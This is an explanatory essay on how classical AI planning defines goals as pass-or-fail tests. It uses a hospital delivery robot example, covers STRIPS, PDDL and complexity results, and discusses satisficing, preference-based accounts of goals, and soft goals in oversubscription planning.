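# Goals in classical AI planning: the fulfilled-or-not test and its limits for obligations, values and other norms

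## What a goal is in classical planning

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out in advance which actions will bring about a desired result. The program, called a planner, takes a description of a situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. Classical planning is the simplest version of the problem. It assumes that the description of the starting situation is complete and accurate, that every action has exactly one possible outcome, that actions take no time and happen one after another, and that there is only one agent. The planner can therefore calculate what the world will be like after any sequence of actions without having to observe it.

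A goal in classical planning is a condition that the final situation either meets or fails to meet. A sequence of actions solves the problem if and only if its final situation meets the condition. The everyday notion of a goal is looser. People half reach their goals, or pursue one for decades, and much of what guides their conduct (a promise, a rule against lying, a concern for fairness) does not look like a description of a final situation. Whether such things fit into a planner's goal depends on what the definition of the planner's test assumes.

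### The delivery task

A robot stands at a store and carries medicine for two wards, A and B. It can travel between the three places in either direction. A trip costs 2 between the store and A, 5 between the store and B, and 4 between A and B. Handing over the medicine costs 0. The goal is that both wards are served.

A formal version begins with a list of facts, the elementary statements that can be true or false. Seven are enough here: at(store), at(A), at(B), carrying(A), carrying(B), served(A) and served(B), where carrying(A) means the robot still has ward A's medicine. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and all other facts are false. The initial state, I, is {at(store), carrying(A), carrying(B)}.

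Each action *a* comes with three sets of facts. Its preconditions, pre(*a*), must hold before the robot can carry it out. Its effects are the facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts that it makes false, del(*a*). So the robot can carry out *a* in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the resulting state is

result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

Applying an action removes from the old state what the action makes false, then adds what it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving from x to y has the precondition at(x), deletes at(x) and adds at(y). Handing over at ward x has the preconditions at(x) and carrying(x), deletes carrying(x) and adds served(x).

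The goal condition, G, is {served(A), served(B)}, which means "served(A) and served(B)". Every state that contains both facts is a goal state. The initial state, the set of actions and the goal condition together make up the planning task. A plan for the task is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that the robot can carry out and that ends in a goal state. The robot can carry out the sequence if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions have produced. The sequence ends in a goal state if G ⊆ *s*ₙ, where *s*ₙ is the last state. A sequence that the robot can carry out but that ends in any other state is called a course of action rather than a plan.

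The robot can reach twelve states in this task, since it can be in three places and each ward is either served or not. Three of the twelve are goal states, one for each place where the robot might be standing once both wards have their medicine. The most direct possibilities look like this:

| Sequence | Cost | Served at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A, then B | 2 + 4 = 6 | A and B | plan |
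| Serve B, then A | 5 + 4 = 9 | A and B | plan |
| Serve B only | 5 | B | failure |
| Serve A only | 2 | A | failure |
| Do nothing | 0 | neither | failure |

There are infinitely many other plans, because the robot may wander before or between its deliveries. In the lower half of the table, serving A alone gives one ward its medicine at a cost of 2, but by the definition it fails exactly as doing nothing does. Neither ends in a goal state, and the definition doesn't distinguish between plans that fail.

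### From the General Problem Solver to STRIPS

The idea of a goal as a test is about as old as artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used it in the General Problem Solver (GPS), which *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented as a program for problems in general rather than for one puzzle or game. GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator (now called an action) relevant to reducing it. If the operator does not apply yet, making it apply becomes a subproblem.

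Nearly two decades later, Newell and Simon (1976) stated the underlying notion in its most general form. In their account, stating a problem means designating "a test for a class of symbol structures", which are the solutions, and a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. In their chess example, checkmate is a simple test for a won position, but no known generator produces only winning moves. Players and programs therefore generate alternatives and evaluate them with approximate measures of how promising a position is. These measures come in degrees, as do the differences in GPS, but they only guide the search, and a promising position is not a win unless it leads to checkmate.

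Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, expressed planning in formal logic in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969). A goal becomes a theorem stating that a suitable state exists. Suppose that an object is at place b in state *s*₁. The axiom for pushing is that, for every state *s*, if the object is at b in *s*, then it is at c in the state push(object, b, c, *s*). The user asks the program to prove that the object is at c in some state. The proof is constructive, so it also finds such a state, *s* = push(object, b, c, *s*₁). This expression names the final state by naming the actions that lead to it. If the object has to go on to a place d, the answer is one push expression nested inside another, and the robot reads its instructions from the innermost expression outwards.

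Green states explicitly that any sequence of actions will do if it leads into the target class of states. He also shows that a proof that the goal is reachable may not give a usable plan. In one of his examples, an automaton starts at a, and its only move from there leads to either b or c, but nobody knows which. One action reaches the goal from b, and a different action reaches it from c. The program can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is an "or" of two sequences, and the automaton would have to find out where it is before it could choose between them. Green handles this case with a conditional operation. Classical planning avoids it by assuming that each action has one known outcome.

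In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) pointed out a practical defect in the method. The system had to prove all unchanged and irrelevant properties of the world again after every change of state. In the delivery task, the planner would have to prove that ward A still has its medicine after the robot drives on to ward B. Researchers call this the frame problem: most actions leave most facts unchanged, and a logical description has to express that somehow. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, identified a second problem. Green's system combined two quite different searches, one through possible states of the world and one for proofs about a single state, and they thought this made it grossly inefficient.

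Their answer was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, designed for a robot that moved about and rearranged objects. STRIPS computes the new state outside the logic. Each operator has a precondition, a list of what to add and a list of what to delete, and everything the operator does not mention stays as it is. (The formula for result(*s*, *a*) above is a simplified later version of this convention.) STRIPS uses the theorem prover only within each state, to check which operators apply and whether the state satisfies the goal. Goals are logical formulas. In Nilsson and Fikes's example, the goal of pushing a box to place b becomes "there is something that is a box and is at b", which any box can satisfy.

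*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), published the following year, defines the task in the same way, as finding a sequence of operators that turns the initial model of the world into one in which the goal formula can be proved true. Fikes and Nilsson later observed that planning research had concentrated on this formulation for many years, often using the STRIPS representation itself. *Readings in Planning* (Allen, Hendler and Tate, 1990), a collection of the field's main papers, puts GPS, Green and STRIPS together in a chapter called "Beginnings".

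### Writing a goal in PDDL

Researchers today mostly write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. ICAPS, the field's main conference, describes it in *PDDL2.1* as the standard language for the purpose. A committee under Drew McDermott devised it for a planning competition in 1998, so that different planners could compete on the same problems. The most basic level of the language is still called STRIPS, and it roughly matches what the 1971 system supported, according to a Linköping University guide, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

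A PDDL description has two parts. The domain defines the predicates and actions, and the problem adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Leaving costs aside, the problem part of the delivery task could read:

```
(define (problem two-wards)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects store A B)
  (:init (at store) (carrying A) (carrying B))
  (:goal (and (served A) (served B))))
```

The two lists in this description look alike but work differently. The initial state lists every fact that is true at the start. As Haslum explains in *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, another guide with that title, any atom (single fact) that the user does not list there is false by definition, so leaving out (served A) means that ward A has not been served. The goal is a formula, and a fact that does not occur in it may be true or false at the end. Planners call such facts "don't care". The goal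 does not include (at store), for example, so the plan can succeed whether the robot ends up at the store or somewhere else.

If the robot's final position matters, the user has to include it in the goal. Suppose the hospital wants the robot back at the store and adds (at store) as a third condition. Neither of the two plans above now achieves the goal. The robot must make a round trip, which costs 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 if it serves A first and 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 if it serves B first, so the order of delivery no longer affects the cost.

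*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language's first manual, contains a well-known example of the same kind. A man has a dictionary and a briefcase at home, with his paycheck inside the briefcase. He wants the dictionary and the briefcase at the office but would rather keep the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves whatever is in it, so the obvious plan, putting the dictionary in and leaving, would take the paycheck along. The goal in the manual therefore has three conditions: the briefcase is at the office, the dictionary is at the office, and the paycheck is at home. The third condition means that the plan must include taking the paycheck out before he leaves. Without it, a plan that took the paycheck to work would be as good a solution as one that left it at home, even though the paycheck started out where he wanted it.

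Beyond its basic level, PDDL allows goals that are more complex than a list of conditions. They can use "or", "not", "if … then", "there is" and "for all", though many planners support only some of these. For example, a robot that serves ward A and stops satisfies the goal (or (served A) (served B)). A robot that serves both wards also satisfies it, and the two results count as equally good.

Richer formulas still use predicates that have no intrinsic meaning. Haslum points out that this is true of every PDDL predicate except equality. The meaning of (served A) depends entirely on which actions make it true or false and on whether it holds at the start. If a modeller renamed the predicate "cured" or "treated fairly" throughout, the planner would return the same plans.

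### Five parts of the fulfilled-or-not assumption

The assumption behind all this is that a goal sorts outcomes into successes and failures and carries no further information about them. It is convenient to have one name for it, the fulfilled-or-not assumption, but it combines several assumptions that can fail separately:

1. There are only two verdicts.
2. Only the final state counts.
3. Every listed condition is required.
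4. Each state settles the question.
5. Nothing unlisted matters.

Because a goal can only be fulfilled or not fulfilled, serving only A counts the same as doing nothing. For the same reason, no way of fulfilling the goal counts as better than another.

Whether a classical goal is met depends only on the final state. A robot that serves A, returns to the store and then drives to B ends in the same state as one that goes straight from A to B, so the two sequences must get the same verdict. This restriction is separate from having only two verdicts, because a goal about the whole trajectory, the entire sequence of states, can also be simply met or not met.

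The "and" in the goal requires every listed condition to hold. No condition counts for more than another, and success on one cannot make up for failure on another. A user who would accept one ward if two proved impossible cannot express this with a conjunction. The disjunction above does not help either, since one ward satisfies it as fully as two. Such a user needs something like an optional goal.

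The fourth assumption, that in every state the goal condition either holds or doesn't, is easy to overlook because the modern definition guarantees it. A state is a set of facts, and a fact is either in the set or not. In the original STRIPS, a state was a collection of logical formulas, which could leave a question open. If the only information about a box was that it was at b or at c, neither position followed. Nilsson and Fikes also gave their theorem prover a fixed amount of effort. If it had not proved the goal by then, STRIPS went on looking for operators, whether the goal was false, undecided or merely hard to prove. Under the present convention the planner no longer encounters these cases, but the modeller still has to deal with them. Suppose the robot leaves the medicine in the corridor outside ward A and a nurse finds it an hour later. The modeller has to decide in advance whether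 that counts as serving the ward, by specifying which actions add the fact served(A).

As the paycheck example shows, a condition that is not on the list cannot affect the verdict, but it may well matter to the person who set the task. Adding the missing condition works well if someone has thought of it. The delivery goal has no condition about whether the robot blocks a doorway, wakes the patients or uses a lift that somebody else needs. Some of these could become facts in the model. Until they do, a plan that makes the delivery but wakes every patient on ward A still fulfils the goal.

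Each of the five is true by definition as a description of the formalism, but as a description of what people want from the robot, it is an empirical claim and will often be false. The hospital, for example, presumably prefers one served ward to none. A planner can therefore be correct under the formalism while its users have good reason to complain, and anyone who objects to classical goals needs to make clear whether the objection is to the formalism or to how well it matches what users want.

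Action costs might seem to soften the assumption, and they do so only in one place. In PDDL a user can give each action a cost, keep a running total and add a line asking the planner to minimise the total:

```
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

The planner should then prefer A-then-B, which costs 6, to B-then-A, which costs 9. But the goal condition first excludes every course of action that fails, and the metric ranks only the rest. If it ranked all courses of action, doing nothing would always rank first, since it costs 0. So the cost of serving A alone, 2, is never compared with the cost of serving both wards, 6, and no reduction in cost can compensate for an unserved ward. Even among successful plans, the ranking is optional in practice. Haslum notes that most planners optimise only one particular metric, and many just look for any plan as quickly as possible. If the task has no metric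 line, a planner that returns the plan costing 9 has solved it.

### Obligation, permission, value

Preconditions, effects and goals describe what the robot can do and what would count as success. Ghallab and colleagues state that PDDL is meant to express the "physics" of a domain. They call an action "legal" when its preconditions hold and "illegal" when they do not, but these words have no moral or legal sense here. For example, moving the briefcase to the place where it already is would be illegal but not blameworthy.

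Norms are another sort of rule, which make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. An obligation might require the robot to bring ward A its medicine before noon, while a prohibition might forbid it to enter the isolation corridor. The robot may still be able to enter the corridor, but if it does, it violates the prohibition, which continues to exist. A permission to use the staff lift leaves the choice open, so the robot does no wrong whether it uses the lift or takes the ramp.

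A goal condition specifies what counts as success on a task, regardless of who set the task or why. It is not by itself an obligation, a value or any other norm. The formula would be the same whether the hospital was obliged to serve both wards or someone had chosen the two wards to test the robot.

A value is a lasting concern, such as safety or honesty, that gives people reasons to adopt goals. Concern for the patients' health is a reason to give the robot its delivery goal this morning. That goal is finished once both wards have their medicine, but the concern continues. Tomorrow it will be a reason for another delivery, or perhaps for withholding one if a doctor changes a prescription.

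People use normative concepts such as obligation, permission, harm, fairness and honesty to say what ought to be done or what is good. Some of these concepts come in degrees. For example, serving both wards within the hour is fairer than serving A at once and B in the evening, which is fairer than never serving B. Permission is ordinarily a yes-or-no matter, since the robot either may use the lift or may not, and it makes little sense to call one permitted route more permitted than another. Some concepts, such as harm, can be used in both ways, because we can ask whether a late delivery harmed a patient and also how badly. People can turn a graded concept into a yes-or-no one by setting a threshold, for instance by counting a schedule as fair if no ward waits more than an hour. A planner could test for that, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and the test doesn't distinguish a wait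 of 59 minutes from a wait of five.

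## Why planners use a yes-or-no test, and what it says about preference

Planners use yes-or-no tests mainly because the tests help with search and require little from the user, although they ignore much of what people care about. These reasons of convenience leave open what a goal implies about anyone's preferences, a question that AI researchers Michael Wellman and Jon Doyle took up in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991).

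### Stopping, working backwards and proving failure

A planner needs a test for when to stop searching, and a goal condition provides one that requires checking only a single state. If the first plan it finds for the delivery task is B-then-A, it can stop there. If it had to return the lowest-cost plan, it would have to keep searching, because the final state doesn't show whether a lower-cost plan exists. Even after finding A-then-B, it would have to rule out every plan with a cost below 6. Wellman and Doyle criticize goals in other respects but count this "locally testable" stopping criterion among their advantages.

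The planner can also start from the end. Take an action *a* that might come last in a plan. After *a*, every fact in the goal condition G must be true, so each of them is either a fact that *a* makes true or one that was true already. The preconditions of *a* must have held too. Provided that *a* deletes nothing in G, the condition that has to hold just before *a* is therefore

(G \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*).

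In the delivery task, let the last action be handing over at ward B. It adds served(B), and its preconditions are at(B) and carrying(B). The condition before it is

({served(A), served(B)} \ {served(B)}) ∪ {at(B), carrying(B)} = {served(A), at(B), carrying(B)}.

In this condition, ward A already has its medicine and the robot is at B with the medicine for B. This is a goal condition like the original, so the planner can repeat the step. Working back through the trip from A to B gives {served(A), at(A), carrying(B)}. Working back through the handover at A gives {at(A), carrying(A), carrying(B)}, and through the trip from the store to A gives {at(store), carrying(A), carrying(B)}. That is the initial state, so the four actions, read forwards, are a plan. The proviso about deleting matters if the robot also has to end up at the store. Then the last action could not be a trip from the store to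 A, because that trip makes at(store) false.

This method needs a condition to work backward from. "As good as possible" is not one, because whether a state is best depends on which other states the robot could have reached.

A yes-or-no test also lets a planner prove that a task has no solution. Bylander (1994) explains why in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. With *n* facts there are at most 2ⁿ states. If a plan passes through the same state twice, the planner can cut everything between the two visits and the rest will still reach the goal. A shortest plan therefore has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, and a search through all sequences up to that length either finds a plan or shows that there is none. Suppose building work closes every route to ward B. The robot can then reach only four states, since it is either at the store or at A, and ward A is either served or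 not. None contains served(B), so the planner can report with certainty that there is no plan.

Finally, goals are easy to write down. The user of the delivery robot names two facts. With twenty wards, the user would name twenty, even though the robot could reach 21 × 2²⁰ states, or about 22 million. Decision theory usually uses a utility function instead, which gives every possible outcome a number. In *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Wellman and Doyle (1992) write that specifying one over an entire domain puts "unwarranted burdens on the modeler". Their example is a large military transport operation, where the planner might have to consider money, lateness, the amount and type of cargo, strain on vehicles and safety. They propose building the function from smaller ones, each covering one feature or a few. But a separate function for safety makes sense only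 if preferences about safety don't depend on the values of the other features, and the user still has more to decide than with a list of facts.

### Planning is still hard

Planning is still hard. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every instance of such a problem, and computer scientists generally assume that none exists, though they have not proved it.

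The first half of Bylander's proof shows that planning belongs to the class by describing a procedure that uses little memory. The procedure checks whether the robot can get from one state to another in *N* steps by trying each state in turn as the halfway point and checking each half of the route the same way. It may take an enormous amount of time, but it has to store only the halfway points it is currently trying, about log₂ *N* of them, which is *n* when *N* is 2ⁿ.

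The other half shows that planning is as hard as anything in the class. Bylander translates any computation with limited memory into a planning task. The facts record what is in each memory position, the actions are the steps of the computation, and the goal is one fact, "accept". A plan exists if and only if the computation accepts its input. A goal can't be simpler than one fact, so the difficulty must come from the actions. Each action is simple too. The proof uses only actions with two preconditions and two effects, and handing over medicine in the delivery task already has that many.

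Bylander suspected that planning tasks would become easier if each action had one effect and a limited number of preconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers refuted this by showing that two preconditions are enough for PSPACE-completeness. The case of one precondition and one effect is still open. Edelkamp and colleagues found by computer that, with five facts, a shortest plan in this case can need 29 actions and pass through 30 of the 32 possible states.

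According to *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014), planning remains PSPACE-complete even when the goal must describe the final state completely. Leaving facts out of the goal therefore doesn't move planning into a harder complexity class.

Accepting a plan of any length, rather than insisting on a short one, makes no difference to the complexity class in general. Bylander shows that deciding whether there is a plan of at most *k* actions is PSPACE-complete too. It does help in some special cases. If every action changes a single fact and requires only that certain facts be true, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists. Deciding whether one exists with at most *k* actions is NP-complete, which computer scientists also take to mean that no method is fast in every case. Stacking blocks shows a similar difference, since a planner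 can always put all the blocks on the table and build the required stacks from there, but finding the smallest number of moves is hard.

These results concern the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planning systems succeed in practice, and reports Bylander's view that they do so by exploiting the structure of particular domains. The case for goals is therefore fairly modest. Goals give a search something definite to look for and sometimes make the problem much easier, but whether the search finishes in reasonable time depends largely on the actions.

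### Satisficing and "enough"

Simon had defended the yes-or-no test on different grounds three years before he and Newell presented GPS. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he objected to economists' assumption that a chooser knows the value of every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest value. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complex situations, and proposed a simpler rule. The chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The boundary is the chooser's aspiration level. Simon later called this satisficing.

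One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, though any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon gives two reasons why the seller can often do without comparing the two. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that he must accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will ever offer $25,000. Or the extra money may matter so little to him that two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, are a good approximation to his real preferences.

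The rule can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for moves that led to clearly won positions rather than for the best move. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position.

He also extended the rule to aims with no common measure, such as salary, climate and prestige in a choice between jobs. Each aim has its own minimum, and a job is satisfactory only if it meets all of them. An excellent salary cannot make up for a climate slightly below the minimum, just as meeting some of a goal's required conditions cannot make up for missing another.

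Unlike a planner's goal, Simon's aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. If the routes to ward B are closed, someone choosing in this way would eventually settle for serving ward A. A classical planner reports that there is no plan, and somebody else has to lower the goal. In an appendix, Simon works out how the house seller could set his minimum price rationally. Each day, it should equal the price he can expect to get if he refuses that day's offers and sets his later minimums optimally. To calculate it, he would need almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that information starts high, watches what people offer and adjusts. So a threshold makes a choice easier once set, but finding a good one may be as difficult as the choice it was meant to simplify.

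Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, draws a similar contrast for artificial agents, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine that tries to maximise the number of paper clips. She points out that a goal in AI planning is either achieved or not, so the equivalent there might be "enough paper clips". If the goal is at least 1,000 clips, a planner has nothing further to achieve once there are 1,000. But a plan that produces a million also fulfils the goal, which doesn't favour the smaller number. A user who objects to the surplus has to add an upper limit or a cost.

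### Wellman and Doyle's objection

Simon was interested in how limited creatures can choose sensibly, while Wellman and Doyle ask what could justify the choice. They start from the premises that a planner divides outcomes into those that fulfill the goal and those that don't, and that outcomes within the same group differ in ways the agent cares about.

Their example is the hungry monkey, a stock character in planning research who has to work out how to reach some bananas. Among the outcomes in which the monkey has bananas, some involve a longer wait, fewer or worse bananas, or a slip on a peel along the way. The monkey might also win the state lottery ten years later, with or without the bananas. Many outcomes that satisfy the goal are therefore worse for the monkey than many that do not. (An outcome here can be the whole history of the agent's life as well as a final state, so the slip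 counts even if the monkey recovers.)

The goal alone therefore cannot justify choosing one plan over another when several would obtain the bananas, and it provides no guidance when none would. A monkey that considered only the bananas could choose badly by its own preferences, but we would find nothing wrong with its choice if we treated the goal as the whole of those preferences.

The argument also assumes, from decision theory, that a rational choice is one whose outcome the agent likes at least as much as that of any available alternative. Someone who follows Simon may reply that no creature can compare all the alternatives, and that taking the first satisfactory one is rational under the circumstances. Wellman and Doyle accept that computation is limited, but they treat the limits as part of the procedure for deciding and still use preferences to describe what the agent is trying to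 achieve. On this view, goals are a useful approximation to preferences. Simon's own paper leaves room for this, since he writes that to judge whether one procedure is more rational than another, we usually need a broader standard that treats both as approximations. The dispute is therefore more about what makes a plan good enough than about whether a planner may stop at one that is.

*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) shows a problem with using goals to rank outcomes. If a goal is taken to mean that every outcome satisfying it is at least as good as every outcome that does not, then having several goals leaves only three levels of preference: total success, partial success and total failure. Suppose the goals are "ward A is served" and "ward B is served". By the goal for A, serving only A must be at least as good as serving only B, and by the goal for B, the reverse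 must also hold. The two outcomes must therefore be equally good, even if A has one patient and B has thirty. With three wards, serving two would be no better than serving one.

### All else equal

The repair is to compare outcomes only when they are otherwise alike. On this account a goal is a proposition that the agent prefers to its negation, all else being equal. Write γ for the proposition, *b* for everything else about the outcome, and ≽ for "is at least as good as". Then γ is a goal if

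(γ, *b*) ≽ (¬γ, *b*)

for every *b* for which both outcomes are possible. It is a strict goal if, in addition, the outcome with γ is actually better for at least one *b*. A monkey can have bananas as a goal in this sense and still prefer an outcome without bananas to one with bananas and a broken leg, because those two outcomes differ in more than the bananas.

Wellman and Doyle use framings to define "everything else". A framing describes each outcome by a fixed list of attributes, and no two outcomes get the same description. All else is equal between two outcomes if they agree on every listed attribute except the one under consideration.

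The seven facts of the delivery task would not work as the list of attributes, because in every state the robot can reach, carrying(A) is true exactly when served(A) is false. No two outcomes could then differ in served(A) alone, and with nothing to compare, both served(A) and its negation would count as goals under the definition. A better list has four attributes: whether A is served, whether B is served, where the robot ends up, and what its trips cost.

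With these attributes, consider the robot's route from the store past ward A to ward B. It costs 6 and ends at B whether or not the robot hands anything over on the way. There are four possible outcomes:

| Handed over at | Cost | Final position | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | B | at least as good as the other three |
| A only | 6 | B | at least as good as neither; not ranked against B only |
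| B only | 6 | B | at least as good as neither; not ranked against A only |
| Neither | 6 | B | no better than the other three |

The classical test grouped the last three rows as failures. The repaired account ranks serving one ward at least as high as serving none. It leaves serving only A and serving only B unranked, which is different from calling them equally good. A hospital with thirty patients on ward B can add that B matters more without contradicting either goal.

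### How the description changes the goals

What counts as a goal still depends on the framing. Wellman and Doyle show this with three independent propositions: "I am wearing a raincoat", "I am out in the rain" and "my dog has no fleas". All else being equal, the speaker prefers a dog without fleas and prefers not to be out in the rain. The speaker prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise.

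If the attributes are the three propositions themselves, the dog having no fleas and not being out in the rain are goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because wearing one is worse in dry conditions and going without one is worse in the rain.

Now describe the same outcomes differently. Keep the attributes for the raincoat and the fleas, but replace the one for rain with two combined attributes, "raincoat and not in the rain" and "no raincoat and not in the rain". The four possible situations look like this:

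| Raincoat | In the rain | Raincoat and not in the rain | No raincoat and not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | yes |

The new list still distinguishes all the outcomes. To test whether wearing a raincoat is a goal, we compare outcomes that differ in the raincoat but agree on both combined attributes. Only the first two rows qualify, and in both the speaker is out in the rain. The speaker prefers the one with the raincoat, so wearing a raincoat is now a goal. If the combined attributes were "raincoat and in the rain" and "no raincoat and in the rain", the only possible comparison would be between the two dry outcomes, and not wearing a raincoat would be a goal. The speaker's preferences are the same under every list.

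Some goals do not depend on the framing. Wellman and Doyle prove that if a proposition is a goal in a framing where every combination of attribute values is possible, it is a goal in every other framing too. The dog's freedom from fleas is one example. Whether something is a goal can depend on the framing when people want it under some circumstances but not others, which is probably true of most things a planner works on.

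They suggest several ways to handle this. The goal can include a qualification, as in "I am wearing a raincoat or I am not out in the rain". It can apply only to outcomes in which it is raining. Or it can be what the speaker really cares about, such as being dry. Each of these requires knowing why the speaker wanted the raincoat, which the goal "wear a raincoat" leaves out.

### Splitting a goal into subgoals

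Planners often break a goal into parts and work on them separately. For a goal with "and", they may treat each conjunct as a subgoal, and for a goal with "or", they may pick one alternative. Wellman and Doyle ask whether the parts are still goals, meaning things the agent prefers.

Doyle and colleagues show that if an agent wants each of two conditions, and the conditions concern different facts, then the agent also wants both together and wants at least one of them to hold. This result takes "all else" to mean all the facts that the conditions do not mention, and it can fail under other framings. However, wanting both together does not imply wanting each one. They give a counterexample with four outcomes, in which having both conditions is best, having neither is second, and having only one or the other is worse than having neither.

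A hospital could have such preferences. Suppose wards A and B exchange patients every day, and the robot is bringing a new drug that nobody should take together with the old one. Serving both wards is best. Serving neither is next best, since everyone stays on the old drug. Serving only one is dangerous, because patients who change wards could take both drugs. "Both wards are served" is then a goal, but "ward A is served" is not, because serving A makes things worse if B is not served.

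The same can happen with "or". Suppose the day store and the night store can each send ward A its medicine, and a second delivery would only be wasteful. "The day store or the night store delivers" is a goal, since even two deliveries are better than none. "The day store delivers" is not a goal by itself, because its delivery is wasted if the night store has already delivered.

For a classical planner this is harmless as long as it finds a complete plan and the robot carries it out, since the final state then satisfies the whole condition. It can cause problems when something interrupts the robot halfway, or when a designer decides that achieving some subgoals is better than achieving none. Doyle and colleagues warn that a planner that splits goals this way either risks making choices that conflict with the preferences behind them or relies on extra assumptions about those preferences.

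Subgoals that come from working backwards are an even clearer case. In the delivery task, one subgoal was that the robot should be at B. Nobody at the hospital needs to care whether it is there. The robot has to be at B only because a particular plan would fail otherwise. The word "goal" covers both conditions like this one and the outcomes that someone wants.

### Conflict, strength and commitment

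The repaired definition deliberately leaves much undecided. When the robot can serve only one ward, the two goals conflict and neither prevails. Doyle and colleagues prove that further reasoning from the goals cannot settle such conflicts. If one outcome cannot be obtained from another simply by giving up some of the other's goals, there is always a possible set of preferences that fits all the goals and ranks the first outcome above the second. This holds in either order for serving only A and serving only B, so the two goals are consistent with preferring either outcome.

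The definition also contains no measure of how strongly the agent prefers one thing to another. Driving straight to B and serving only that ward costs 5, while going through A and serving both costs 6. Any hospital would presumably accept the extra 1. But the two outcomes differ in cost as well as in whether A is served, so all else is not equal and the goals do not rank them. Adding a preference for lower costs does not help, because it favours the shorter trip while the goal of serving A favours the longer one. To rank them, the hospital has to specify how much serving a ward is worth to it, for instance as a number.

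Wellman and Doyle also leave commitment out of their definition of a goal. They observe that in most planning systems a goal expresses both a desire for a state and some commitment to pursuing it, but an agent can have the desire without the commitment. All else being equal, the hospital may want both wards served, the patients asleep, the lift free and the robot's battery full, but it has sent the robot out only to serve the wards. It can also want incompatible things without being confused, such as having the same robot at both wards at noon, but it would be a mistake to commit the robot to both.

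This omission matters for the computational case too. According to Wellman and Doyle themselves, much of a goal's usefulness to a planner comes from the commitment. The commitment fixes some features of the outcome in advance, which leaves fewer to compare and gives the search a direction. A preference for served wards, all else being equal, is one consideration among many, and a planner can have it without starting to work on it.

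## Soft goals and degrees of fulfilment

If a robot cannot serve both wards, the hospital would presumably rather it served one than neither, and a ward would rather get its medicine ten minutes late than not at all. Both preferences conflict with the fulfilled-or-not assumption, but they require different changes to it. The hospital has two goals, of which the robot can meet one, while the ward has a single goal, medicine by a certain time, which the robot can meet more or less fully.

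The phrase "partial satisfaction" commonly covers both cases where achieving some of several goals is better than achieving none and cases where a single goal can be met to different degrees. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, call the first kind a trade-off among goals. For example, someone who asks for three library books may be glad to have two if the third is out, though each book either arrives or doesn't. They use "partial satisfaction" for the second kind, as when a depot would rather have three tons of rock than two and has no use for less than two.

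Planners use soft goals to handle trade-offs among goals. A soft goal is an optional goal with a stated worth, but a plan still either meets it or doesn't. Representing a single goal as partly met requires a degree of fulfilment, a value on an ordered scale that measures how far the goal has been met.

### Most worth within a limit, or worth minus cost

*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith 2004) describes a problem that NASA faces regularly. Telescopes such as Hubble receive far more observation requests than they can carry out, and geologists would like a Mars rover to visit more rocks than its time and energy allow. In oversubscription planning, each goal *g* has a worth *u*(*g*), and the planner looks for a plan π that achieves goals with the highest total worth while keeping its cost *c*(π) within a limit *b*.

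In the same year, van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, concentrated on a version that subtracts the cost from the worth. The planner maximises the net benefit,

Σ *u*(*g*) − *c*(π),

where the sum covers the goals that π achieves.

Suppose the hospital decides that serving ward A is worth 10 and serving ward B is worth 3. The cheapest ways to produce the four possible results are:

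| Served | Worth | Cost | Net benefit | Within a cost limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| A and B | 13 | 6 | 7 | no |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B only | 3 | 5 | −2 | yes |

With a cost limit of 5, the original task has no plan, because serving both wards costs at least 6. Serving A alone solves the oversubscribed task. Serving B alone would also fit the limit but is worth less.

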